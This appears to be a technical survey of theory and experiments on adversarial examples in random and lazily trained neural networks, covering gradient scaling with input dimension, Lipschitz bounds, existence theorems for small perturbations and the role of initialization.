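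After about 50 passes through the data, the average loss gradient on training images kept shrinking and no longer depended on image size, even without PGD training. On test images, it kept growing and scaled with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialization.

Part of this gap may come from the loss function, which is nearly flat where the network is confident and correct, as it is on most training images. The growth on test images is harder to explain this way. The share of test predictions that an attack could change also rose late in training, while ordinary test error was still falling. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest made the networks less vulnerable but slightly less accurate.

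### Whether the network or the data is responsible

In other theorems, the effect of dimension comes from the data. If the images of a class spread evenly enough through a high-dimensional cube, almost all of them lie close to the boundary of any region that fills less than half the cube, so every classifier has adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, checked this premise on three image collections. They enclosed each class in a box and found that the boxes' volume shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. With volumes this small, the theoretical lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative for realistic perturbations, so it doesn't guarantee that any exist.

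Networks still became more vulnerable as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, combining four architectures, four training or defence methods, and versions of each image collection at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the correctly classified images. If the gradient's length and the margins stayed constant, this number would fall as 1/d, or 39-fold from the smallest to the largest images. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 6-fold on food photographs and more than 20-fold on identifying which AI system had generated an image.

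Individual architectures varied more. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard residual network, the number fell about 8-fold on food pictures and 130-fold on generated pictures. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than the exponent. Adversarial training made the food network far more robust at every size, but the number still fell about 6-fold. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, by contrast, strong PGD training removed the dependence. One possible reason for the difference is that a network loses nothing by averaging copied pixels, whereas the fine detail in a real photograph helps to classify it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture causes the trend.

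### The steepest point of a random network

The global Lipschitz constant can be much larger than the gradient at a typical input. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) bounded this constant in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* for random ReLU networks with one output and the NTK variances from the table. The results below are their bounds divided by √d, which converts them to the usual He initialization.

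With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant lies between two positive constants that do not depend on the width, the input dimension or the distribution of the biases. The gradient at the steepest point is therefore at most a constant factor larger than at a typical one. For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues proved a lower bound that is also constant, but their upper bound contains the factor (3√2)^(L−1), which is about 1.9 million for ten hidden layers. This factor arises because the proof multiplies the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices, as if the direction one layer stretches most always came out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most.

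Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed this gap for wide networks without biases. Up to constant factors, and with high probability, the Lipschitz constant is

Λ ≈ √(1 + ln(L − 1))

where L − 1 is the number of hidden layers. The right-hand side is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. Depth thus makes the steepest point steeper, but extremely slowly.

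The logarithm comes from counting slopes. With every layer except the last held fixed, the slope at a given input in a given direction is a Gaussian variable whose standard deviation is of order 1/√d in He scaling. Λ is the largest of these variables, and the largest of k such variables is at most about √(2 ln k) standard deviations. Nearby inputs switch nearly the same ReLUs on and off and have nearly the same slopes, so only a finite number k of slopes need counting. In a deeper network, slopes can differ between closer inputs, down to a distance that shrinks as a power of 1/(L − 1). In d dimensions ln k is therefore of order d(1 + ln(L − 1)), and multiplying its square root by 1/√d gives the formula. For the lower bound, Dirksen and colleagues showed that about this many slopes do differ, so the logarithm cannot be removed by a better proof.

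For a max-norm attack, the corresponding constant is √d times larger, which agrees with the growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found at typical inputs. For attacks that concentrate on a few pixels, the relevant quantity is the largest single coordinate of the gradient, which is of order √(ln d / d) at a typical input but reaches order √(1 + ln(L − 1)) somewhere in the input space.

The matching bounds on the gradient at the steepest point require a width of at least a constant times d(L − 1)⁶(1 + ln(L − 1)). For CIFAR-10 images and ten hidden layers, that is about ten billion neurons per layer even if the constant is 1. The bound on the gradient at a single fixed input needs only a width of order (L − 1)²(1 + ln(L − 1)). In the same example, again with a constant of 1, that is about 330 neurons per layer, which is much closer to practical sizes.

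With random biases, the same lower bound holds, but the upper bound is weaker. For common choices such as Gaussian biases of fixed variance, Dirksen and colleagues obtained an upper bound of order √(L − 1) + √(ln m). The true growth with depth and width could lie anywhere between the lower and upper bounds. All of these bounds apply to networks before training. Dirksen and colleagues did not extend them to trained ReLU networks, even in the lazy regime, and left that to future work.

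## Why random wide networks have adversarial examples near most inputs

An adversarial example here is a nearby input at which the output has the opposite sign. For a random ReLU network, the first-order estimate of the distance to such an input is about 1/√d of the original input's length. This estimate would fail if the slope flattened or reversed before the output reached zero, but a series of papers between 2020 and 2026 ruled this out for most random networks of moderate depth.

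### One gradient step in a two-layer network

Bubeck and colleagues give the simplest version of the argument, for the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j φ(v_j · x)

where the sum runs over the m hidden neurons. The first-layer weights v_j are Gaussian with variance 1/d, and each output weight a_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has length √d, as it does when its coordinates have a mean square of 1.

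The output f(x) is of order 1. Each v_j · x is a standard normal variable, and the ReLU halves its mean square from 1 to 1/2. Because the signs a_j are random, products of different neurons' terms average to zero, so the mean square of f(x) is also 1/2. For large m, f(x) is approximately normal.

The gradient, (1/√m) Σ a_j φ′(v_j · x) v_j, also has length of order 1. Each v_j has length about 1 and about half the neurons are active, so the mean squared length is again 1/2. The squared length varies little between random draws when m and d are large.

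The first-order flip distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ therefore has nearly the same distribution as the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Its median is 0.67, and the distance is below 2 in about 95% of random draws. A CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 has length √3072 ≈ 55, so the median distance is 1.2% of that length.

The distance to an adversarial example is short because the gradient is almost perpendicular to the input x. The product of their lengths is about 39, but their inner product, which equals the output, is typically only about 0.7. A random linear function in high dimensions has the same property, and the random network is almost a random linear function near x.

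The argument also requires showing that the gradient barely changes over the distance the attacker moves. If it changes by at most a fraction q of its initial length, a gradient step changes the output by at least 1 − q times the first-order prediction.

For a smooth activation, the change in the gradient depends on the second derivative of f, which in the direction of a unit vector u is (1/√m) Σ a_j φ″(v_j · x)(v_j · u)². Each factor (v_j · u)² is about 1/d, and the random signs keep the sum at order 1/d. The attacker can choose u, but the number of substantially different directions is only exponential in d, and the largest of that many roughly Gaussian values is about √d times the typical one. The curvature is therefore at most of order 1/√d in any direction, up to logarithmic factors. Over a distance R the gradient changes by at most about R/√d, which is small when R is much smaller than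 √d.

A ReLU network has no second derivative, and its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, but few neurons switch over a short distance. If the perturbation has length R, is perpendicular to x and does not depend on the weights, the fraction of neurons that switch is arctan(R/√d)/π. With R = 0.67 and d = 3,072, this is 0.4%, or about four neurons in a network of width 1,000. These switches change the gradient by about 9% of its length, which is too little to prevent the flip.

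An attacker's perturbation depends on the weights because it follows the gradient. Proofs must therefore either control the network's behavior in every direction at once or handle this dependence directly. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from better ways of doing so.

### From shrinking layers to unlimited width

Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They assumed that the depth is constant and that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Under these conditions, gradient flow on the input rather than the weights changes the output's sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

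Daniely and Schacham's proof allows the gradient to change direction along the path, as long as it never becomes short. A constant fraction of the neurons in each layer stays active throughout. Switching off a neuron deletes a column from the next weight matrix. A random matrix with far more columns than rows can still produce outputs in every direction after losing a large fraction of its columns, so the gradient, which is a product of such matrices, keeps a length of order 1. They conjectured that the result doesn't require each layer to be narrower than the last, and that convolutional networks behave the same way. Later papers have largely confirmed both conjectures.

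Bubeck and colleagues dropped the shrinking requirement for two-layer networks and proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. For smooth activations, their theorem holds for any large width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For the ReLU, the width m must lie between about d(ln d)² and exp(d^0.24). Both limits come from the proof, which checks a finite grid of perturbations and then bounds what can happen between grid points. A tiny move away from a grid point can switch up to 4d neurons on or off, which shifts the gradient by roughly √(d/m), so m must be much larger than d. The upper limit exists because a wider network needs a finer grid.

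The ReLU proof also works if the attacker moves along Σ a_j v_j instead of the gradient. This direction does not depend on the input, so the same direction, taken with a plus or minus sign, fools the network at most inputs. It makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the gradient, so the perturbation must be about √2 times as long, with a first-order median length of 0.95 instead of 0.67.

Peter Bartlett, Sébastien Bubeck and Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri extended the single-step result to deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. Their theorem holds for any constant depth if the narrowest layer's width exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Widths that are polynomial in one another meet this condition. The theorem also covers two-layer networks with m close to d, which the earlier theorems had left out.

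The proof splits the change in the gradient into one term per layer, for the neurons that switch on or off in that layer. To bound a term for all short perturbations at once, Bartlett and colleagues place a grid in the narrowest layer that the signal has passed through so far, because the set of perturbed signals has the fewest dimensions there and the grid needs the fewest points. Their bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with depth because they use crude estimates that allow the output and the gradient to change by a factor of 2 at every layer. The typical ratio between the two, however, does not depend on depth.

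A different starting variance only rescales the output of a bias-free ReLU network, so LeCun, He and NTK initialization give the same flip distances.

The earlier results held only up to a maximum width, so exponentially wide networks could still have been more robust. This matters because much of the theory treats wide networks as approximations to infinitely wide ones. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this limit for any constant depth by studying the network only along the gradient, the one direction the attacker uses.

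The proof uses a technique called Gaussian conditioning. In a two-layer network with first-layer weight matrix V, the vector Vx determines which neurons are active at the input x. The components of the weights perpendicular to x are independent of Vx, so they keep their original distribution when Vx is fixed. The gradient is then exactly a small multiple of x plus a random Gaussian vector perpendicular to x. Repeating the conditioning step gives the distribution of the output at the perturbed input. The proof does not use a grid, so the width can grow at any rate, and the result also holds in the infinite-width limit.

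The proof also gives the success rate of a gradient step of fixed length r. In a two-layer ReLU network, as the width and input dimension d grow, this rate approaches the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −r and r, exactly as the first-order approximation predicts. For the rate to approach 100%, the step length must grow with d, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

Montanari and Wu allow almost any non-constant activation, but for activations other than the ReLU, the scale of the signal matters. Suppose each neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. If the network's input vector is much shorter than √d, hardly any neuron reaches that threshold, so the network's output stays at zero under small perturbations. Smaller initial weights in the first layer would have the same effect, so the claim that initial variance is irrelevant applies to bias-free ReLU networks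 but not to all networks.

None of these theorems gives a useful guarantee at practical sizes. The ReLU theorem of Bubeck and colleagues requires a width both above about 200,000 and below about 80 when d = 3,072, every unspecified constant is set to 1 and a 37% chance of failure is allowed. The two conditions become compatible only when d exceeds about two million. No real network is wide enough for the proof of Bartlett and colleagues, which uses a logarithm raised to the power 240 for a single hidden layer. Montanari and Wu give an explicit bound on the failure rate for two-layer networks, but one of its terms alone is 0.62 at d = 3,072 and m = 1,000, again with a constant of 1.

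Experiments show that the conclusion holds at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues drew random ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers and looked for the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, the attack succeeded every time once d and m exceeded about 50. At d = 50, a step of 20 times the gradient is longer than the input, so the success rate alone is weak evidence that small perturbations are enough. Stronger evidence is that the average multiple needed stayed roughly constant as d and m grew, while the input's length grew as √d. The deeper networks showed the same pattern, although they had to be larger before every attack succeeded.

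### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they use the same weights at every position of the image, so a convolutional layer has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected layer of the same size. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a symmetry of the random weights instead of the gradient.

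Suppose the input has n positions with c channels each, so that d = nc and each position holds a vector of c numbers. Applying the same rotation to all n vectors has the same effect on the network as rotating the first layer's weights, and a rotation does not change the distribution of Gaussian weights. A random network at a fixed input therefore behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated copy of that input.

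An isoperimetric inequality then completes the proof. If a set contains a non-negligible fraction of all rotations, almost every rotation is close to the set. So if the network's output is positive on a non-negligible fraction of the rotated copies and negative on another, almost every copy is close to one where the output has the opposite sign.

If the activation is odd, meaning φ(−u) = −φ(u), and c is even, the network gives each sign to half of the copies. Only the first layer then needs random weights, and the later layers can have any width and depth. Because the ReLU is not odd, Daniely had to prove separately that both signs occur often enough in ReLU networks. That proof requires constant depth and many channels in every layer.

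The distance guaranteed for every input is of order ‖x‖/√c, which depends on the number of channels c, not the total number of coordinates. It is shorter if the vectors at different positions point in different directions. Even so, for a colour photograph, which has three channels, the bound would exceed ‖x‖. The proof gives no method for finding the adversarial example.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that adversarial examples exist at the shorter distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the total number of coordinates in x, and that one gradient step flips the sign of the output with probability at least 95%. As in the argument for two-layer networks, the proof bounds the output, the gradient and the change in the gradient. To bound the change in the gradient, Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier decomposition, which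 splits each convolution into small matrices that each handle one or two frequencies and whose stretching factors are easy to bound.

The shorter distance requires stricter conditions. The activation must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for it too. The depth must be constant, and the number of channels must not increase too much from layer to layer. Every layer, including the input, needs at least a constant times ln n channels. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, ln n is about 6.9, so three colour channels would be too few if the constant were 1.

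### How close the nearest adversarial example can be

The theorems so far show that an adversarial example lies within a certain distance, but not whether a much closer one exists. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* that there usually isn't a much closer one. In the limit of infinite width, a random network is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. De Palma et al. bounded the probability that the output of this Gaussian process reaches zero anywhere within a given distance of x.

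If the coordinates of x are of order 1, the nearest adversarial example is usually no closer than about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The same holds for any p if one measures both the perturbation and the input in the p-norm. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling, and its bounds do not depend on the variances of the weights or biases.

The theorem's scaling matches the upper bounds, but its constant is loose, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. For a fully connected network with d = 3,072 and an input of length 55, the theorem implies that with probability at least one half, no adversarial example lies within a Euclidean distance of 0.004. The first-order median distance for the two-layer network is about 175 times larger. The guarantee is also weaker for networks that reduce the image before the final layer. Shrinking a 32-by-32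 image to a single position divides the guaranteed distance by 32, though this does not show that the network is less robust.

Dirksen and colleagues derived a global Lipschitz constant for wide bias-free ReLU networks of finite width. Dividing a typical output by that constant gives a similar lower bound on the flip distance, of order ‖x‖/√(d(1 + ln(L − 1))). Together with the upper bounds, this means the flip distance is about ‖x‖/√d for any constant depth.

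De Palma and colleagues proved a much stronger guarantee for perturbations whose direction does not depend on the weights. In a fully connected network, moving an input by 6.1% of its length in such a direction changes the output's sign with probability at most 10%. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this is a distance of 3.4. A step of that length along the gradient of the two-layer network flips the sign in more than 99.9% of random draws, according to the first-order estimate. So adversarial examples are close to almost every input but lie in few directions.

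De Palma and colleagues attacked random residual networks with three blocks, using 200 networks and 10 random images per network at each image size. Once the number of input coordinates d reached about 100, the median Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial example they found stayed roughly constant as d grew, while the max-norm distance shrank as 1/√d. Both results agree with the theory, although the theorems that prove adversarial examples exist do not cover networks with residual connections.

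The theorems compare as follows, with d for the number of input coordinates and c for the number of input channels:

| Work | Random networks covered | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Constant depth; each layer much narrower than the last | Gradient flow flips the sign within about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two-layer, ReLU or smooth activation | Width subexponential in d; for the ReLU, also well above d | One gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d flips the sign |
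| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Constant depth; no exponential gap between widths | One gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d flips the sign |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | Constant depth; all widths grow, with no upper limit | One gradient step slightly longer than order ‖x‖/√d succeeds with probability approaching 1 |
| Daniely | Convolutional, odd activation or ReLU | For the ReLU, constant depth and many channels | An adversarial example exists within order ‖x‖/√c, up to logarithmic factors for the ReLU |
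| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation | Constant depth; enough channels, without large increases between layers | One gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d flips the sign |
| De Palma and colleagues | Most standard architectures, ReLU | Infinite width | Usually no adversarial example much closer than ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors |

### Very deep networks, trained weights and structured data

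Most of the existence theorems assume a constant depth, and for ReLU networks they need some limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if a random ReLU network has at least d³ hidden layers, and widths in a suitable range far above the depth, its output is almost the same for all inputs of equal length. With probability at least 90%, the output has the same sign for all of these inputs, so none of them is an adversarial example for another.

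The reason is that each ReLU layer brings signals closer together. If two signals enter a wide random layer at an angle θ, they leave it at an angle θ′ with

cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ

For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine of the angle between their hidden representations is 0.32 after one layer, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. A wide network's outputs for the two inputs have opposite signs in about 40% of random draws of the weights with one hidden layer, but in 16% with ten.

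This seems to conflict with the finding that the ratio of output to gradient length does not depend on depth. The gradient in these deep networks is still steep compared with the output, but it must change within a very short distance, so the output never reaches zero. The first-order estimate of the flip distance therefore fails. Montanari and Wu also expect random networks to become rougher with depth. They point out that a network that assigns each sign to a fair share of the inputs on a high-dimensional sphere must still have adversarial examples near most of them. But in a very deep network, a single gradient step may not find these examples.

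For a CIFAR-10 image, d³ is about 29 billion layers, far more than any real network has. How quickly adversarial examples become rarer as depth grows from a constant to d³ layers is an open question.

Training also breaks the theorems' assumption that the input is fixed before the weights are drawn, because trained weights depend on the data. Extending the results to lazily trained networks requires further arguments, and for other trained networks the experiments here are only suggestive. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They scaled the images to length 28 and attacked 1,000 of them by gradient descent. For most images, they found an adversarial example a few units away. That distance is a larger share of the input's length than in the CIFAR-10 calculation, partly because these images have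 only 784 pixels.

De Palma and colleagues compared random and trained residual networks. Training to tell even from odd digits hardly changed the median distance to an adversarial example on digit images. Training on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two groups, reduced it by roughly a factor of three. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks relied on noise-like patterns, since accuracy was 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. Training can also force the distance down when two nearly identical training images have different labels, because a network that fits both must change its output between them.

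The existence theorems assume nothing about the structure of the data. Daniely and Schacham stress that their result, unlike theorems based on the geometry of the data, holds for any distribution of inputs, even one on which some other classifier would be robust. But the guarantee covers only most inputs, and the perturbation may point in any direction in the input space.

The perturbed image therefore doesn't have to resemble real data. If the attacker is limited to a subspace of dimension s, the first-order flip distance typically grows by the factor √(d/s) given earlier for random subspaces. With d = 3,072 and s = 30, the median distance rises from 0.67 to about 6.8, or 12% of the input's length.

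## How lazy training keeps the weakness of the starting network

The theorems on random networks do not directly cover trained ones, but in lazy training the weights end up very close to where they started. A two-layer network trained this way can classify well and still keep most of the steep random gradient that made it vulnerable at the start. How much of that gradient remains depends on how far the weights move, how much data there is, how long training lasts and whether the network's initial output was zero.

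### Adversarial examples in every network near the start

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study the random two-layer ReLU network of Bubeck and colleagues,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j φ(w_j · x)

in units that give the inputs length 1 and each first-layer weight a starting variance of 1. Training leaves the random output signs a_j alone. A trained network counts as lazy if every weight vector satisfies

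‖w_j − w_j(0)‖ ≤ C₀/√m

where w_j(0) is the starting value and C₀ is a constant that does not depend on m or d.

Their theorem shows that, for a fixed input x and with high probability over the random start, one step along the input gradient flips the sign of the output for every network that meets this condition. The step has length of order 1/√d, a small fraction of the input's length when d is large. Because the theorem covers all these networks at once, it holds for any training method, and even adversarial training cannot find a robust network among them. The theorem also covers networks that meet the condition only after rescaling all first-layer weights, which does not change any prediction.

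A corollary extends the result from one input to a distribution on the unit sphere. With high probability, every network in the range misclassifies at least 90% of inputs under an attack of this size (up to logarithmic factors). This follows from Markov's inequality. If any fixed input escapes the attack with probability at most γ, then the expected share of inputs that escape is also at most γ, so the share itself exceeds 10% with probability at most 10γ.

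Such small movements can fit the labels without removing the gradient. For example, with d = 784, m = 100,000 and C₀ = 10, each weight vector starts with a length of about 28 and may move by 0.03, or 0.1% of its length. Each movement changes its neuron's signal by at most C₀/√m. Summed over the m neurons and multiplied by 1/√m, these changes can shift the output by up to C₀ = 10, while its typical size at the start is only 0.7.

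The input gradient is the signed sum of the active neurons' weight vectors divided by √m, and its initial length is about √(d/2), or 20 in the example. Moving the active neurons' weight vectors changes it by at most C₀, which follows from the same sum as before. Training can also change the gradient by switching neurons on or off, but a neuron can switch only if w_j(0) · x, which is a standard normal variable, lies within C₀/√m of zero. About 2.5% of the neurons do in the example, and the share shrinks as 1/√m. As d and m grow, both effects become small compared with √d. The trained network therefore has an output of order 1 and a gradient of order √d, so the first-order flip distance is of order 1/√d.

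It remains to show that the gradient stays nearly constant over the length of the attack. For this, Wang and colleagues adapt the grid argument of Bubeck and colleagues, which again requires both a minimum and a maximum width. Up to constants, the condition is

d^2.4 ≤ m ≤ exp(d^0.24)

If the constants are 1, no width satisfies both inequalities until the input dimension d reaches about three million. For an image with 784 pixels, the width would have to be both above 8.8 million and below 141. The theorem therefore applies to very large input dimensions, and only experiments can show whether its conclusion holds at practical sizes.

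### Experiments on handwritten zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues trained such networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The images were resized to between 25 and 784 pixels, and the networks had widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Training stopped if any weight vector left the allowed range, but every network still had a test error below 1%. The gradient's length grew roughly as √d, and the shortest gradient step that flipped the prediction shrank roughly as 1/√d relative to the input. When they raised C₀ from 10 to as much as 40, the attacker needed a longer step.

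Adversarial training used PGD and moved the weights back into the allowed range after each update. At width 1,000 and C₀ = 10, the networks withstood small attacks, but robust accuracy dropped to zero once the attack budget was slightly above 5/√d. The dependence on d agrees with the theorem, but for a full-size image this budget is 18% of the image's length, compared with a first-order median flip distance of 2.4% for an untrained network with the same input dimension. Adversarial training with weights kept near their starting values therefore improved robustness considerably, although it could not change the 1/√d scaling.

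In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the budget at 0.2 and the image size at 784 pixels, and varied how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy was near zero when the limit was well below 25/√m, and the networks became completely robust to PGD when it was slightly above. They conclude that robustness may require going beyond the lazy regime. However, a limit of 25/√m still fits their definition of lazy training if C₀ is larger. At width 1,000, this limit is 0.79, or about 3% of a weight vector's length. The experiment is good evidence that robustness improves as the weights move further, but it does not show that they have to move far.

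### A quadratic target with unlimited data

Wang and colleagues' theorem limits what a lazy network can do but does not describe the function it learns. Dohmatob and Bietti calculate that function's sensitivity in a simpler setting, where the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the target is

f*(x) = x · Bx − tr B

Here B is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, and subtracting its trace gives the target a mean of zero. Training data are unlimited and free of noise, so errors come only from limits on what a model can represent. The width m and the input dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio ρ = m/d. Normalized test error is the mean squared error divided by the target's mean square, so a model that always outputs zero has a normalized error of 1. Normalized sensitivity is the ratio S(f)²/S(f*)² of squared Sobolev seminorms.

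The feature-learning model is a network with squared activations, Σ (w_j · x)² + s. Training updates every w_j and the offset s on a fresh example at each step. The network converges to the best rank-m approximation of B, so its normalized sensitivity is the sum of the m largest squared eigenvalues of B divided by the sum of all the squared eigenvalues.

In the random features model, the frozen first-layer weights are Gaussian with a covariance matrix Γ of trace 1. What matters here is how well the random weights match the target, measured by the alignment

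α = tr(BΓ) / (‖B‖ ‖Γ‖)

where ‖B‖² is the sum of B's squared entries. For the activation u² − 1, Dohmatob and Bietti's general formula reduces to a normalized sensitivity of

α² · m‖Γ‖² / (1 + m‖Γ‖²)

which approaches α² as the ratio of width to input dimension grows. The covariance of the starting weights thus limits what even a very wide random features model can learn. If Γ is proportional to B, then α = 1 and the model can approach the target. If the weights have the same variance in every direction, α² is (tr B)²/(d‖B‖²).

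The tangent model uses squared activations and keeps the linear term of the Taylor expansion around the random first-layer weights, but leaves out the starting function. With the same variance in every direction and ρ ≤ 1, its normalized sensitivity is

1 − (1 − ρ)²(1 − α²) − (1 − ρ)α²

This follows from a test-error formula by Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019). When B is a multiple of the identity matrix, α = 1 and the sensitivity is ρ. Once the width reaches the input dimension, the model fits any B exactly and the sensitivity is 1.

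In all three models, normalized test error and normalized sensitivity add up to 1 in the limit. The reason is Pythagoras' theorem. A quadratic function x · Mx − tr M, with M symmetric, has variance 2‖M‖² and a mean squared gradient of 4‖M‖², so its squared Sobolev seminorm is always twice its variance. Each model finds the closest function to f* that it can represent, which leaves an error f* − f uncorrelated with f. Hence

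E f*² = E f² + E (f* − f)²

and dividing by E f*² gives normalized sensitivity plus normalized test error on the right and 1 on the left.

The argument requires the learned function to be quadratic. Random features with other activations, such as the ReLU, also contain linear and higher-degree parts, which have a different ratio of squared seminorm to variance. For these activations, the sum approaches 1 only when m/d also goes to infinity. Dohmatob and Bietti state the relation for the tangent model only when B is a multiple of the identity. Their sensitivity formula for other targets uses weights that do not minimize the test error, but with the minimizing weights, the relation holds for every B.

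The models differ most when the target depends on few directions. The table gives normalized sensitivities at m = d/2, with the same starting variance in every direction:

| Model | Target with B a multiple of the identity | Target that depends on one direction, (b · x)² − ‖b‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Tangent model | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random features, activation u² − 1 | 0.33 | close to 0 |

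Dohmatob and Bietti describe this relation as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the relation is weak evidence of adversarial vulnerability, because none of these models is more sensitive than the target, and those with low sensitivity have learned less of the target.

### What training leaves of the starting function

A real network's Taylor expansion also contains its random starting function f₀. Dohmatob and Bietti add it back to the tangent model, using frozen random output weights with variance 1/m. According to their theorem, the average test error stays the same, but the normalized sensitivity increases by that of f₀, which is about 1/‖B‖².

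They tested this with d = 450, widths from 10 to 1,500 and a million training examples to approximate unlimited data. The starting weights had covariance I/d, where I is the identity matrix, and only the scale of the target varied. With B = I/√d, the initialization is small relative to the target, and the formula adds about 1 to the normalized sensitivity. With B = I/d, the initialization is large relative to the target, and it adds about 450. The simulated curves matched the theory, and the large initialization made the reported robustness much worse without affecting the test error.

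But the theorem cannot be right for the complete trained network. The starting function is f₀(x) = Σ z_j (w_j · x)², where the z_j are the output weights. The tangent model can represent this function exactly, since changing each w_j by −w_j/2 adds −f₀ to the output. With unlimited data, training therefore removes f₀ completely and reaches the same function as it would without f₀. The published proof calculates the gradient of the learned correction alone. That correction is more sensitive because it cancels f₀, but adding f₀ back removes the extra sensitivity.

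The case m ≥ d confirms this. The test error is then zero, so the trained function equals the target and has the same sensitivity. The same holds in the simulation, because a million noiseless examples are enough to determine the roughly 101,000 coefficients of a quadratic function of 450 inputs. The complete network cannot have both an unchanged test error and a much higher sensitivity, so the simulation probably also measured only the correction.

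Cancelling f₀ in this way also requires large weight changes, equal to a sizeable fraction of the weights' own length when width and input dimension are similar. The tangent model allows this because it is linear by definition, but a real network that changed this much would no longer be lazy in Wang and colleagues' sense.

If training stops early, the trained network keeps part of its starting function. Dohmatob and Bietti show this for a network that trains only its output layer, with a penalty λ on the squared change in the weights. The penalty acts like stopping at a time proportional to 1/λ. How much remains depends on the matrix of average products between pairs of random features. Along an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue u, the starting output weights keep a fraction λ/(u + λ) of their size. If u is nine times λ, a tenth remains, and without a penalty nothing remains. The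 remaining weights increase both the test error and the sensitivity on average.

A shortage of data has a similar effect, because a lazily trained network keeps the part of f₀ that the data do not remove. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, proved that a regression network ends at

f(x) = f_zero(x) + [f₀(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ f₀(X)]

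where f_zero is the solution from a zero start, K is the tangent kernel and X stands for the training inputs. The bracket is what remains of f₀. It is zero at the training inputs and shrinks everywhere as the data increase.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the bracket consists mainly of the high frequencies of f₀, which a limited number of examples cannot determine. High frequencies reduce robustness because a rapid oscillation has a steep gradient relative to its amplitude. They trained a wide network with large starting weights on ten points from a sine curve. Its output fluctuated between the points, and the formula predicted the final function accurately.

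For the two-layer network of Wang and colleagues, the formula also gives the average effect on sensitivity. Reversing all the output signs reverses f₀ but does not change the first layer's tangent kernel, so the cross term between f_zero and the bracket averages to zero:

average S(f)² = average S(f_zero)² + average S(bracket)²

The starting function therefore adds sensitivity only through the part of it that fitting the training data does not remove. That part can be large in high dimensions. For example, a general quadratic function of a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million coefficients, far more than the 50,000 training images can determine.

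### Starting from an output of zero

The usual remedy is to pair the weights, as in the mirror initialization of Hou and colleagues, so that the starting function is zero. Zhang and colleagues' version, called antisymmetrical initialization, divides the difference between two copies of a network g by √2:

f(x) = (g(x; w) − g(x; w′)) / √2, with w′ = w at the start

Each copy then contributes half of the original tangent kernel, so the kernel as a whole is unchanged.

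Simpler ways of getting a small starting output change the kernel. Drawing smaller weights shrinks it, which slows training and can end the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues proposed a "doubling trick" that duplicates only the neurons of the last hidden layer and gives the duplicates opposite output weights. Zhang and colleagues showed that in a deeper network this doubles the last two layers' contribution to the kernel and removes the contribution of all earlier layers. This loss does not occur in two-layer networks, which have no earlier layers. For these networks, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) treats antisymmetrical initialization as a simple way to control which solution gradient descent favours.

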